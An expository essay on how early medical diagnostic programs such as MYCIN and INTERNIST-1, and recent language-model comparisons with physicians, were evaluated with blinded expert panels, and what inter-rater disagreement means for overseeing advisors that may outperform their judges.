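# What early medical expert system evaluations teach about overseeing superhuman advisors

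## What did the early diagnostic programs do, and who could judge them?

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge collected from human specialists. Medicine was among the first fields to have such programs. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for severe infections, and a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which made diagnoses across internal medicine. In Leeds, England, surgeons and computer scientists ran a program that used statistics on earlier patients to diagnose acute abdominal pain. The Leeds program was not strictly an expert system, since it contained no specialist's rules, but its makers also had to show that doctors could rely on its output.

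It was hard to prove that the early diagnostic programs gave good advice, because good doctors often disagree about what good advice is, and in many cases there is no other standard to judge it by. The builders used panels of specialists, selected sets of cases, and counts of how often the judges agreed. AI developers now face a harder version of this problem, because the advice may be better than anything the people checking it could produce.

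*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) traces computer diagnosis to the 1960s, when researchers tried flow charts, Boolean algebra and other formal techniques and found them of little practical value outside extremely narrow problems. Researchers then turned their attention to how experienced doctors reason, and to programs that might imitate that reasoning.

### From findings to advice

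MYCIN dealt with how to treat bacterial infections, which doctors often have to decide before a laboratory has identified the bacterium. Identifying it from a blood sample usually takes a day or two, sometimes longer, and a patient with a severe infection may be too ill to wait. The doctor has to judge whether the infection needs treatment, work out which organisms are likely, list the drugs that would act on them and pick one that suits the patient. MYCIN's knowledge of how to do this came from infectious disease specialists and was stored as separate if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

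*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives several of these rules in English. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (one of two broad groups into which a dye test sorts bacteria), is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The specialist who supplied the rule also supplied the .8, which is a certainty factor, a number between -1 and +1 that expresses how far the evidence supports a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is certain, at -1 it is ruled out, and at 0 there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against.

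The conditions could be uncertain too, and MYCIN rated the if-part of a rule by its least certain condition. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape rates .8 and growth in oxygen rates .6. The if-part therefore rates .6, and the program lowers the conclusion's certainty correspondingly from the rule's full .8.

Once MYCIN had listed the likely organisms, it used further rules to choose drugs. For bacteroides, a kind of bacterium, the list of drugs began with clindamycin and chloramphenicol, at .99 each, and ended with carbenicillin at .27. Another rule removed clindamycin, with a certainty of 1, if the patient had meningitis. So two patients with the same organism could get different advice, as one would expect from a human consultant.

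The program worked backward from its goal, looking for rules that could establish it and prompting the doctor for the facts those rules required. The questions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* cover the drugs the patient is already taking and any recent headache or dizziness. The doctor could also ask for reasons. In a dialogue in *Production Rules for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, the user types HOW and receives the rules behind a conclusion, each with its certainty factor. A doctor who doubted the advice could trace it to these rules, but would still have to judge whether the rules were right.

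INTERNIST-1 scored diseases by how well they matched a patient's findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a store of more than 500 disease profiles, the product of 15 person-years of work. Each profile listed the findings that can occur with one disease and gave each finding two ratings. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also had an import, which rated how much it needs an explanation, regardless of the disease. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. A patient's fever therefore added only 1 point, since so many illnesses cause fever, while its absence subtracted 15,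 since most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have one. Any finding that the disease left unexplained subtracted between 2 and 40 points, depending on its import. The program ranked the diseases by their totals and then compared the leader with its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them explained alone. Miller and colleagues warn that all these numbers are shorthand for judgment, because the medical literature seldom contains true frequencies.

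The Leeds program did use frequencies. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and signs, and the program printed a probability for each of a handful of conditions, such as appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or pancreatitis. It relied on Bayes' theorem, which Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, recommend to doctors as a way of making explicit what they already do by intuition: consider how common a disease is, and then whether the findings support it. In symbols,

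P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

Suppose one disease is three times as common as another, but a certain finding occurs in 80% of patients with the rarer disease and 20% of patients with the more common one. Before the doctor looks for the finding, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the more common disease. If the finding is present, the odds become 4 to 3 in favor of the rarer one. Combining several findings by multiplying in this way assumes that, within each disease, they occur independently of one another. If some symptoms tend to occur together, the method treats them as separate evidence even though they partly overlap. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, note that most computer diagnosis made this assumption, which they dropped in their own work on abdominal pain.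 Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, lists the Leeds work of F. T. de Dombal and coworkers among the notable applications of Bayes' theorem, but argues that in practice there are rarely enough records to estimate the probabilities accurately.

### Why the advice was hard to test

By 1973, MYCIN's builders had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, and the specialists on the team liked what they saw. But the team worried that favorable anecdotes would not be enough, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. Critics had already faulted many projects in AI and medical computing for offering nothing better. The hundred cases were also weak evidence because the team had used them to revise the program's rules whenever something went wrong.

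It was less clear what a proper test should measure. A reference standard is the answer an evaluation treats as correct. At Leeds, the surgeon often found it during the operation. MYCIN's builders had nothing so firm, because people build expert systems, as the chapter puts it, "precisely for those domains in which decisions are highly judgmental." If MYCIN recommended drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory then grew a fifth, so rare that the experts on the case had not expected it either, it would be strange to call the advice wrong. The patient's outcome is not a reliable guide either, because some patients die under the best available treatment and others recover on the wrong drug. The team therefore counted MYCIN's advice as correct whenever it matched the experts' opinion, even if later events proved both wrong. A high score therefore shows that specialists approve of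 the advice, which is sound only so far as their judgment is.

An expert panel is a group of specialists whose judgments serve as the reference standard. Doctors had used such panels to judge other doctors' decisions before anyone used them to evaluate MYCIN. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter of the 1984 book, summarizes a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 patients receiving antibiotics or similar drugs in a community hospital. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational, and placed the rest in between. Those figures were part of the argument for building MYCIN.

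A panel's scores can reflect more than the quality of the advice. An evaluator (a person who judges advice, as distinct from the prescriber who gives it) may mark a computer's advice more harshly or more kindly than a colleague's. The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the evaluators who or what produced the advice. Scores also depend on the case mix, meaning the kinds of cases in the test set, how hard they are and in what proportions they occur. The same program can score well on routine infections and poorly on obscure ones. Scores are also limited by inter-rater agreement, which is how often two evaluators give the same judgment of the same item. Where agreement is low, even a perfect prescriber cannot satisfy every evaluator, and a score that looks mediocre may be close to the best that anyone could get.

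*The Problem of Evaluation* places the formal test of advice within a longer plan for developing an expert system, in nine stages:

1. Design the system, stating its long-range goals and how to tell success from failure.
2. Build a prototype that shows the idea is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases, with comments from experts and users.
4. Evaluate the quality of its decisions formally.
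5. Evaluate formally whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in one trial setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program as wide distribution requires.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updating.

The order of the stages helps builders locate faults. If a system passes the fourth stage but users reject it at the fifth, its builders can look for the fault in, say, the wording of its questions or the terminal, rather than in its medical knowledge. A system that fails the fourth stage goes back to the third for more work. The chapter advises keeping a library of old cases to rerun after each change, because a new rule can spoil advice that used to be good.

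According to the chapter, the third stage is "as far as many systems ever get." The main examples of systems that had reached the fourth were MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program from the research institute SRI International. Essentially no system had undergone a formal evaluation at the fifth. Three years later, Schwartz and colleagues still found few programs, if any, actively serving as consultants to physicians. The evidence on expert systems from this period therefore mostly concerns the quality of their advice on paper. The Leeds program was something of an exception because it ran alongside a working surgical unit.

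### The oversight problem

MYCIN's builders meant it to stand in for infectious disease specialists when none was available. Its typical user would have been a doctor who knew less about infectious disease than the program did, and who could have caught a gross error but probably not a subtle one. This arrangement made sense because specialists elsewhere, who presumably knew at least as much as the program, could examine it beforehand.

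Without such specialists, it is hard to see how people can check an advisor that may be right more often than they are. Here, a superhuman advisor is a system whose advice in some field is right more often than that of the individual people who check it. It can still make mistakes, and it need not be better than all of those people working together. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems are more capable than their supervisors.

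Whether such methods can work depends a good deal on whether checking advice is easier than producing it. The Stanford group that built MYCIN first planned a program that would only monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* relates that they soon realized such a monitor would itself have to be an expert in choosing antibiotics, so they built a consultant instead. Schwartz and colleagues, by contrast, held that a program can check whether a physician's plan is reasonable far more easily than it can create one. Both may be right, since they had different standards of checking in mind. It takes modest knowledge to see that a plan is unreasonable, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug. But judging which of two reasonable plans is better takes about as much knowledge as making the better one, and overseeing a superhuman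 advisor would require this second kind of checking.

The early studies only partly show the problem of judging an advisor that knows more than its evaluators. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked blinded specialists to judge prescriptions by MYCIN and by Stanford doctors for ten cases, and concluded that the program "compares favorably" with the Stanford specialists. This is a claim that MYCIN matched the experts, as judged by other experts. Nobody established that it knew better than the people judging it. The Leeds program did outscore the senior clinicians in its first trial, but an operation usually revealed the right answer, so no evaluator had to recognize a diagnosis better than his own. The specialists judging MYCIN had a milder difficulty. They were fully qualified to judge its advice but still could not agree about it.

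## Why was MYCIN judged blind, and what did that settle?

The Stanford group had specialists judge MYCIN's advice in three formal studies. The group hid from them that they were judging a computer only in the third study. It had found faults in the first two studies by running them, and it designed much of the third to address those faults.

### Two scores of about 75%

Shortliffe ran the first study on cases of bacteremia and reported it in his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, each evaluator ran one case through MYCIN to get a feel for the program, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14. At separate points in each printout, he judged whether the patient needed treatment, which of the organisms found in the laboratory mattered, what they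 were, and whether the chosen drugs covered the likely ones. Overall approval was just under 75%.

The evaluators complained that reading a list of questions gave them no feel for the patient, and some objected to the time the work took. Critics pointed out that all five evaluators came from Stanford, where the program was built. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to particular drugs differ between regions, so a Stanford panel might approve advice that specialists elsewhere would reject. The evaluators also knew that the advice came from a computer, and there was some evidence that they held it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than they would a human consultant. The score seemed low for a program that was supposed to perform like an expert, but no one knew how to interpret it because the group had never measured how often specialists approve of one another's advice.

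The second study, in the mid-1970s, dealt with several of these complaints. Ten evaluators, five from Stanford and five from other centers, received a small fee. Instead of printouts, they got copies of 15 patients' charts up to the moment of the treatment decision, with forms they could fill in mostly by ticking boxes. Some still took more than a year to return the forms. The group had improved MYCIN's rules on bacteremia considerably since the first study, so it was discouraged when approval again came to about 75%. It began to wonder whether any prescriber could get much more than 75% from such a panel.

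The ten evaluators still knew that they were assessing a computer, and their comments showed it. One doubted that the program had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and added that a person would have to see such a patient to judge. The same objection applies to any human specialist who advises from a chart, and to the evaluator, who was also working from a chart.

It is also unclear what the 75% measured. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes it in one place as overall approval of the program's advice, and in another as the share of cases in which a majority of the experts approved. These numbers can be very different. If ten evaluators each approve of 75% of the advice, and their verdicts are independent, a majority of six or more will approve in about 92% of cases. Real specialists tend to object to the same cases, which brings the two figures closer together, but the same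 set of forms could still yield a score in the seventies by the first measure and near 90 by the second. The distinction matters because the group's target was for a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. If the 75% was an average of individual verdicts, the program was closer to that target than it looked.

### The blind comparison

For the third study, the group moved to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, which MYCIN could treat by then. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford, and the researchers wrote a detailed summary of each, ending before treatment began. Yu and colleagues ran MYCIN on these summaries without changing the program. They gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford who had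 no connection with the project: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The eight could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. Each case therefore had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the eight from Stanford, and the treatment the patient had actually received.

The evaluators were eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on managing meningitis. For each case they received the summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and a standard format. They were supposed to write down their own recommendation first, though nothing prevented them from looking ahead. They then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one of them was a computer program. The forms were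 much shorter than before, and the group got its answers in less than half the time the second study had taken.

Yu and colleagues counted a prescription as acceptable if the evaluator gave it either of the first two marks. They also checked each prescription against the organism the laboratory eventually identified.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which a majority of evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
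|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5% on individual ratings, and a majority of the evaluators accepted their treatment in 44% of cases. MYCIN scored higher on both measures, although on the second it only tied with the doctors at the county hospital. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the evaluators wanted a second drug or a different pair of drugs. One of the three, a case of meningococcal meningitis, was a tie. Four evaluators chose penicillin,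 as MYCIN did, while the other four marked penicillin alone as not acceptable and added chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. One more favorable vote in that case would have raised MYCIN's majority score from 70% to 80%.

The last column shows that the panel's ratings measured something other than whether the drugs would have worked. Five of the seven misses were on a single case of tuberculous meningitis, so all five prescribers with any misses must have missed that one. The student made the other two. The two highest-rated faculty members missed the tuberculosis, while the lowest-rated faculty member had no misses.

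A panel has good reasons to look beyond the organism eventually identified, one being that too many drugs can harm a patient. The county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable pathogen, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Still, under this scoring a prescriber who overlooked tuberculosis in one patient could lose at most eight of 80 ratings, which is presumably less weight than a patient with tuberculous meningitis would give the error.

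### What the ranking could and could not show

Before the third study, 75% approval could have meant that MYCIN fell well short of an expert or that it had reached the limit of what specialists will accept from anyone. The human prescribers in that study provided a scale for comparison. Arbitrary marks would have given the student as good a chance of ranking high as the professors, but the student came last, the resident was third from last, and most of the specialists stood well above both. The eight evaluators could evidently recognize expertise, though they were far from unanimous. A prescriber who ranked high was therefore probably good at treating meningitis, or at least good by specialists' standards.

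The scale also showed that the 90% target was unrealistic, at least for cases as hard as these. The best human score was 62.5%, and Yu and colleagues note that three of the five faculty members met the requirements for evaluators. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the faculty's rating at "70-80%" at best, which is higher than anything in the published table but still below 90%. The third study is weaker evidence for the chapter's suggestion that the earlier 75% was better than Stanford's faculty could have done. That 75% came from a different disease, a different panel and evaluators who knew what they were judging. No human prescriber took part in the first two studies, so the comparison is only indirect.

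MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, so a single evaluator could have erased it by changing his mind about two prescriptions. Yu and colleagues relied instead on a test of all ten prescribers, and rejected the hypothesis that the evaluators considered them equally good (F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01).

An F test compares the differences between groups with the scatter inside them, and the degrees of freedom indicate where that scatter came from. The ten prescribers give 10 − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. The 70 is 80 scores less one for each prescriber, and there are 80 scores if each of the eight evaluators gave each prescriber one total. If the researchers had used one score for each prescriber on each case, there would have been 100 scores and 90 degrees of freedom. The test therefore compared the differences between prescribers with the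 disagreement between evaluators. It shows that eight other specialists, given the same ten patients, would probably also have found differences among the prescribers. It leaves open how the prescribers would have done with ten other patients, because it did not include variation between cases as a source of error.

Rejecting equality among all ten is also weak evidence about MYCIN in particular, since the student's low score accounts for much of the result. To compare individual pairs, Yu and colleagues used Tukey's test, which requires a larger gap because there are so many pairs. The published F value implies that two prescribers had to differ by about 22 ratings out of 80 to pass it at the usual 5% level. MYCIN led the student by 28, but its leads of 16 over the resident and 18 over the lowest-rated faculty member were too small to pass. By the same threshold, a program with only 30 acceptable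 ratings would not have differed reliably from the best professor, who had 50. The study therefore supports placing MYCIN above the student and somewhere among the trained prescribers. It could not have established that MYCIN was better than the faculty, and it is only modest evidence that MYCIN was as good.

Yu and colleagues say the study's main limitation was its small number of cases, which they kept low because of the time it required of evaluators, who each had to work through ten complicated cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They add that several hundred other cases, from patient records, current patients and the literature, had confirmed the program's competence, but those tests lacked the blinding and the human comparison that made the third study persuasive.

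The MYCIN studies can't show how much blinding changed the scores, because the group never had the same advice judged both with and without the label. Approval was about 75% when the evaluators knew the advice came from a computer and 65% when they did not, the reverse of what one would expect if prejudice had been holding the score down. But the blinded third study also changed the disease, the cases, the panel and the forms, and any of these could have affected the score. The score was meaningful because nine human prescribers were judged alongside MYCIN, and blinding made that comparison reasonable. Without it, a skeptic could have attributed any gap, in either direction, to the evaluators' feelings about computers.

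### Hiding a language model

MYCIN's advice was easy to disguise because it consisted of a few drugs and their doses, which look the same whether a program or a professor prescribes them. The advisors now being tested are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer in prose, and evaluators may be able to tell that a program wrote it.

The best-known recent comparison avoided most of this difficulty by asking for diagnoses. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., Science, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, since overtaken by newer models, on 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), the model and attending physicians gave second opinions on randomly selected patients at three stages: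 on arrival, at first contact with a physician, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors then scored the opinions without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or outscored the physicians at every stage, and its lead was widest on arrival, when the least information was available.

Gizmodo's *AI Just Beat Doctors at Diagnosing ER Patients. Don't Get All Excited* reports that when patients arrived at the ER, the model's diagnosis was exact or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. That is 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38. The article also reports that the reviewers could not tell the model's diagnoses from the human ones, so the blinding seems to have worked in practice.

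*A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the model each case exactly as it appeared in the hospital's electronic record, whereas earlier studies had usually tidied the material first. The comparison also covered 76 patients, so a few unusual cases would affect its result much less than they would have affected Yu and colleagues'. It is weaker in that only two physicians represented the profession in the emergency-room test. Their scores were five percentage points apart, while the best and worst faculty members in the MYCIN study were 20 points apart. A different pair of physicians might have changed the size of the model's lead considerably.

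Everyone in this comparison worked from text. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports a caveat from Arjun Manrai, one of the study's senior authors, that practicing doctors also listen to the patient and look at X-rays and heart tracings. Restricting everyone to the written record makes blinding possible and also suits a language model.

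When the advice is longer than a diagnosis, blinded evaluators can sometimes still tell who wrote it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on questions about drug treatment, all three evaluators could reliably identify the chatbot's answers despite being formally blinded. The physicians won that comparison, and the paper concedes that recognition may have biased the scores. It cites earlier research by Weis and colleagues that found a bias against medical advice labeled as AI-generated. The evaluators were also among the paper's authors, which is another possible source of bias.

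In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, by contrast, expert graders could not reliably tell AI answers from human ones. They marked answers to medical school essay questions, some written by students and some by Microsoft's Copilot, and then guessed the source of each. They were right 36 times out of 68 (53%), about the rate expected by chance. *Confidence without consensus*, on scientific abstracts in urology, reviews similar experiments in which success at spotting AI text ranged from near-total failure to fairly good accuracy. Removing the names therefore does not guarantee that evaluators are blinded. The simple remedy is to have them guess the source of each answer, as the essay graders did, and to report how often they were right. This was hardly necessary for MYCIN because the evaluators had no reason to suspect that a computer was involved, whereas evaluators today are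 likely to suspect it from the start.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) came closer than the Stanford group to testing the effect of blinding itself. Five hospital physicians each put five real clinical problems to three language models and rated the answers on a five-point scale, knowing which model had written each one. For five further problems, each physician received four answers in randomized form with their sources hidden. Three came from the models and one from a human researcher, and all were edited to the same layout, length and style. The median rating of the models' answers was 4.0 in both stages (p = 0.90).

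The study does not establish that doctors have lost their prejudices about computers. In the open stage the physicians questioned the models themselves, with up to ten follow-up questions, while in the blinded stage researchers did it for them, and the problems were different. Physicians might have been satisfied enough with conversations they had steered themselves to offset some distrust of the machine. The study could also detect only fairly large effects, of about half a point if the ratings varied as widely as the researchers allowed for. In the blinded stage the physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, though the difference in overall scores was not significant.

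### The price of a common format

A conversation is harder to disguise than a written answer. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses and treatment. Tu and colleagues tested it against 20 primary care physicians in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Nature, 2025). Trained actors played patients, as in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which tests medical students and doctors on simulated cases. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *AMIE*, describe the study as a double-blind crossover, in which the actors consulted both AMIE and the physicians, and neither the actors nor the specialists who rated the consultations were told which was which. Everyone typed in a chat window to make this blinding possible.

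AMIE did better than the physicians. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, gives the published results for 159 scenarios. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of them, and the physicians' in 66%. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 90% and among the physicians' first three in 76%. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan report that in an earlier version of the study, with 149 scenarios, the specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures of quality and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26.

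Liévin and colleagues extended the method to treatment over several visits in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Nature, 2026), with 100 scenarios and 21 primary care physicians. Specialists who did not know the source of the plans judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate overall, against 72% of the physicians', according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. This version of AMIE could draw on hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines while it planned, and the specialists' criteria included the use of guidelines (Liévin and Palepu, 2025, *From diagnosis to treatment*). Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, also lists alignment with guidelines among the points on which AMIE scored significantly higher. That alignment may well benefit patients, but blinding the specialists does not correct for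 criteria that happen to favor what one side was built to do.

The shared chat window also had a drawback, because few doctors see patients by typing to them. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan acknowledge that the unfamiliar format probably led the study to underestimate the value of human conversation. Language models, by contrast, are well suited to text chat. The MYCIN study involved a milder version of the same trade-off, since the Stanford specialists had to prescribe for patients they could not examine.

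A later study limits how much of AMIE's success the text format can explain. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians consulted by video call on 100 simulated cases. They kept their cameras off so that appearance would not sway anyone, since AMIE had no face to show. Clinical evaluators still rated AMIE as good as the physicians or better in history-taking, diagnosis, treatment and physical examination, so its diagnostic strength did not depend on typing. The patient actors had preferred AMIE on nearly everything in the first text study, but when they could speak with the physicians, they preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership. The systems, scenarios and doctors all differed between the two studies, but we would expect this change if text chat had hidden some of what doctors do well.

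Comparing an AI with physicians on equal terms is even harder with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed patients of a primary care clinic, and the researchers converted its treatment plans and the physicians' into similar formats. They found no significant difference in overall quality, but AMIE's plans were worse on practicality and cost. The paper attributes this partly to AMIE's limited information about the patients, which gave it good reason to consider a wider range of diseases and therefore order more tests. Putting the plans in a common format could not remove the physicians' advantage in information.

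### Errors that survive blinding

When blinding works, it prevents errors caused by an evaluator's prejudice for or against the prescriber, which is reason enough to keep using it. Evaluators can still misjudge the advice itself.

Good writing can mislead an evaluator. MYCIN's evaluators had no prose to sway them, but a language model can present a mistaken plan in the orderly, confident style that doctors associate with competent colleagues. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not test this directly, since they had made the style uniform in the blinded stage. They found, however, that physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the papers cited in an answer were accurate or relevant. These were practicing physicians asking about their own difficult cases, and an independent researcher could check the citations. If their satisfaction did not reflect even faults that could be checked this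 way, it probably does not reflect subtler ones. Editing all answers to the same style helps make a comparison fair, but it leaves evaluators just as likely to approve a plausible error from one source as from another.

Evaluators may also tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the prescriber, a problem called correlated errors. MYCIN's rules came from infectious disease specialists and the journals they read, and its evaluators were specialists in the same field who read and wrote for those journals. If the whole specialty had wrongly favored a drug, MYCIN would have prescribed it and the panel would have approved, whether or not the evaluation was blinded. Language models also learn from the medical literature, so they probably have a similar overlap with the doctors who judge them.

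The same mechanism can penalize advice for being ahead of its judges. In one of the ten meningitis cases, the relevant treatment was a low dose of the antifungal drug amphotericin B combined with flucytosine, which at the time appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals. MYCIN's builders had kept its rules current enough to include it. An evaluator who had missed those issues could reasonably have marked the combination as a mistake, even without knowing who had recommended it. In another case, most of the panel agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs against tuberculosis, but two evaluators found it not acceptable. Prejudice against computers cannot explain their verdict, because they were blinded, but we cannot tell from the blinding whether the two or the majority were right.

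## What can be concluded when expert judges disagree?

Expert judges can disagree for several reasons, and only some of them leave the panel's average score trustworthy. Two of eight evaluators rejecting a treatment was a mild disagreement by the standards of the MYCIN panel. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the Stanford group, reexamined the 800 judgments from the meningitis study to see how much the evaluators disagreed and whether their disagreement followed a pattern. The journal's editors had made the group shorten its published analysis, and Letsinger's findings stayed in an internal memo until *The Problem of Evaluation* reported them.

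### How much the evaluators disagreed

Letsinger first looked for evaluators who had contradicted themselves. Evaluators had written down their own treatment for each patient, so they should have accepted any identical prescription, but in 15 instances an evaluator did not. In another 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical treatments of the same patient without knowing who had prescribed them. These 37 judgments were 4.6% of the 800 total. The forms may have been the cause, because they showed doses as well as drugs. The group had asked evaluators to judge only the drugs, but some apparently rejected a prescription because they disliked the dose.

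The evaluators contradicted one another far more often than they contradicted themselves. The ten prescribers made an average of 4.2 different recommendations per case, so about 58 of the 100 prescriptions repeated one already on the list. The eight evaluators therefore had roughly 464 chances to judge a repeated treatment inconsistently, and they did so 22 times, or about 5%. Two evaluators disagreed with each other about 41% of the time. The comparison is rough, and it favors the evaluators because they had all ten prescriptions in front of them and could notice the repeats. Still, carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement. Most of it came from opinions that the evaluators held fairly steadily, at least while they filled in the form.

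Each prescription received between 0 and 8 favorable marks. Letsinger counted it as generally acceptable if it had 6 or more, generally unacceptable if it had 2 or fewer, and undecided if it had 3 to 5, because neither side then had a two-thirds majority. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 were undecided. If the marks had been assigned at random, with the same overall share of favorable marks, about 70 would have been undecided.

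Letsinger also compared every possible pair of evaluators. On average, two of them gave the same verdict on 59.1% of the prescriptions. This figure needs a correction, because two people who mark at random will also agree fairly often. The usual one is kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

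*The Problem of Evaluation* gives no kappa, but anyone can work one out from the published figures. The ratings in the table that Yu and colleagues published add up to 428 acceptable marks out of 800, or 53.5%. Two evaluators who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would both accept 0.535 × 0.535 = 28.6% of them and both reject 0.465 × 0.465 = 21.6%. They would therefore agree about 50% of the time, and

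kappa = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

The chapter gives the prescribers' mean score as 0.585, but the table gives 0.535. This may be a misprint, and it matters little, since 0.585 would lower kappa only to about 0.16. Either way, the specialists' agreement was less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The cases were hard. In six of the ten, no organism was visible in the patient's spinal fluid, and Yu and colleagues expected that the specialists would have agreed more on more routine cases.

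### The search for a pattern

Low agreement among evaluators makes it harder to tell good prescribers from bad. If the evaluators had agreed only as often as they disagreed, every prescriber would have received about 40 of the 80 marks, hiding real differences in skill. Letsinger tested three explanations for the disagreement. If any had been correct, the group could have removed some of the disagreement after the fact.

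The rate of agreement varied little from one prescriber to the next (a standard deviation of less than 6 percentage points) and not much more from case to case (just under 10), so the disagreement probably did not come from a few odd prescribers or cases that the group could have set aside.

The evaluators may also have disagreed because some were stricter than others. A strict and a lenient evaluator will often give different marks even if they would rank the prescriptions in the same order, and the group could have adjusted the marks for this. If strictness explained the disagreement, evaluators with similar approval rates should have agreed with each other more than evaluators with different ones. Letsinger ranked the pairs of evaluators by agreement and by similarity of approval rates, and found a correlation of 0.035 between the rankings, which is practically zero.

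Finally, the evaluators might have belonged to different schools of thought, which the group could have analyzed separately. Evaluators 1, 3 and 4 agreed with one another more than average, as did 2 and 6, and members of each cluster agreed less than average with members of the other. But evaluator 8 agreed more than average with all five. The chapter describes the clusters as probably real but too slight to explain much of the disagreement.

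Because all three searches failed, the group had no way to improve the data it had. The failure was also mildly good news, because adding judges can reduce disagreement that has no pattern. If the eight evaluators differed simply because of their individual opinions, those differences would tend to cancel out in a larger panel.

However, Letsinger's searches could have detected only fairly strong patterns. There were eight evaluators, and the 100 prescriptions contained only about 42 different treatments, so two evaluators who differed over one treatment might count as disagreeing four or five times. Evaluators can also disagree on principle without forming groups that persist from case to case. The four-to-four split over adding chloramphenicol in the meningococcal case was a difference of policy, even if the same eight people divided differently on the next patient.

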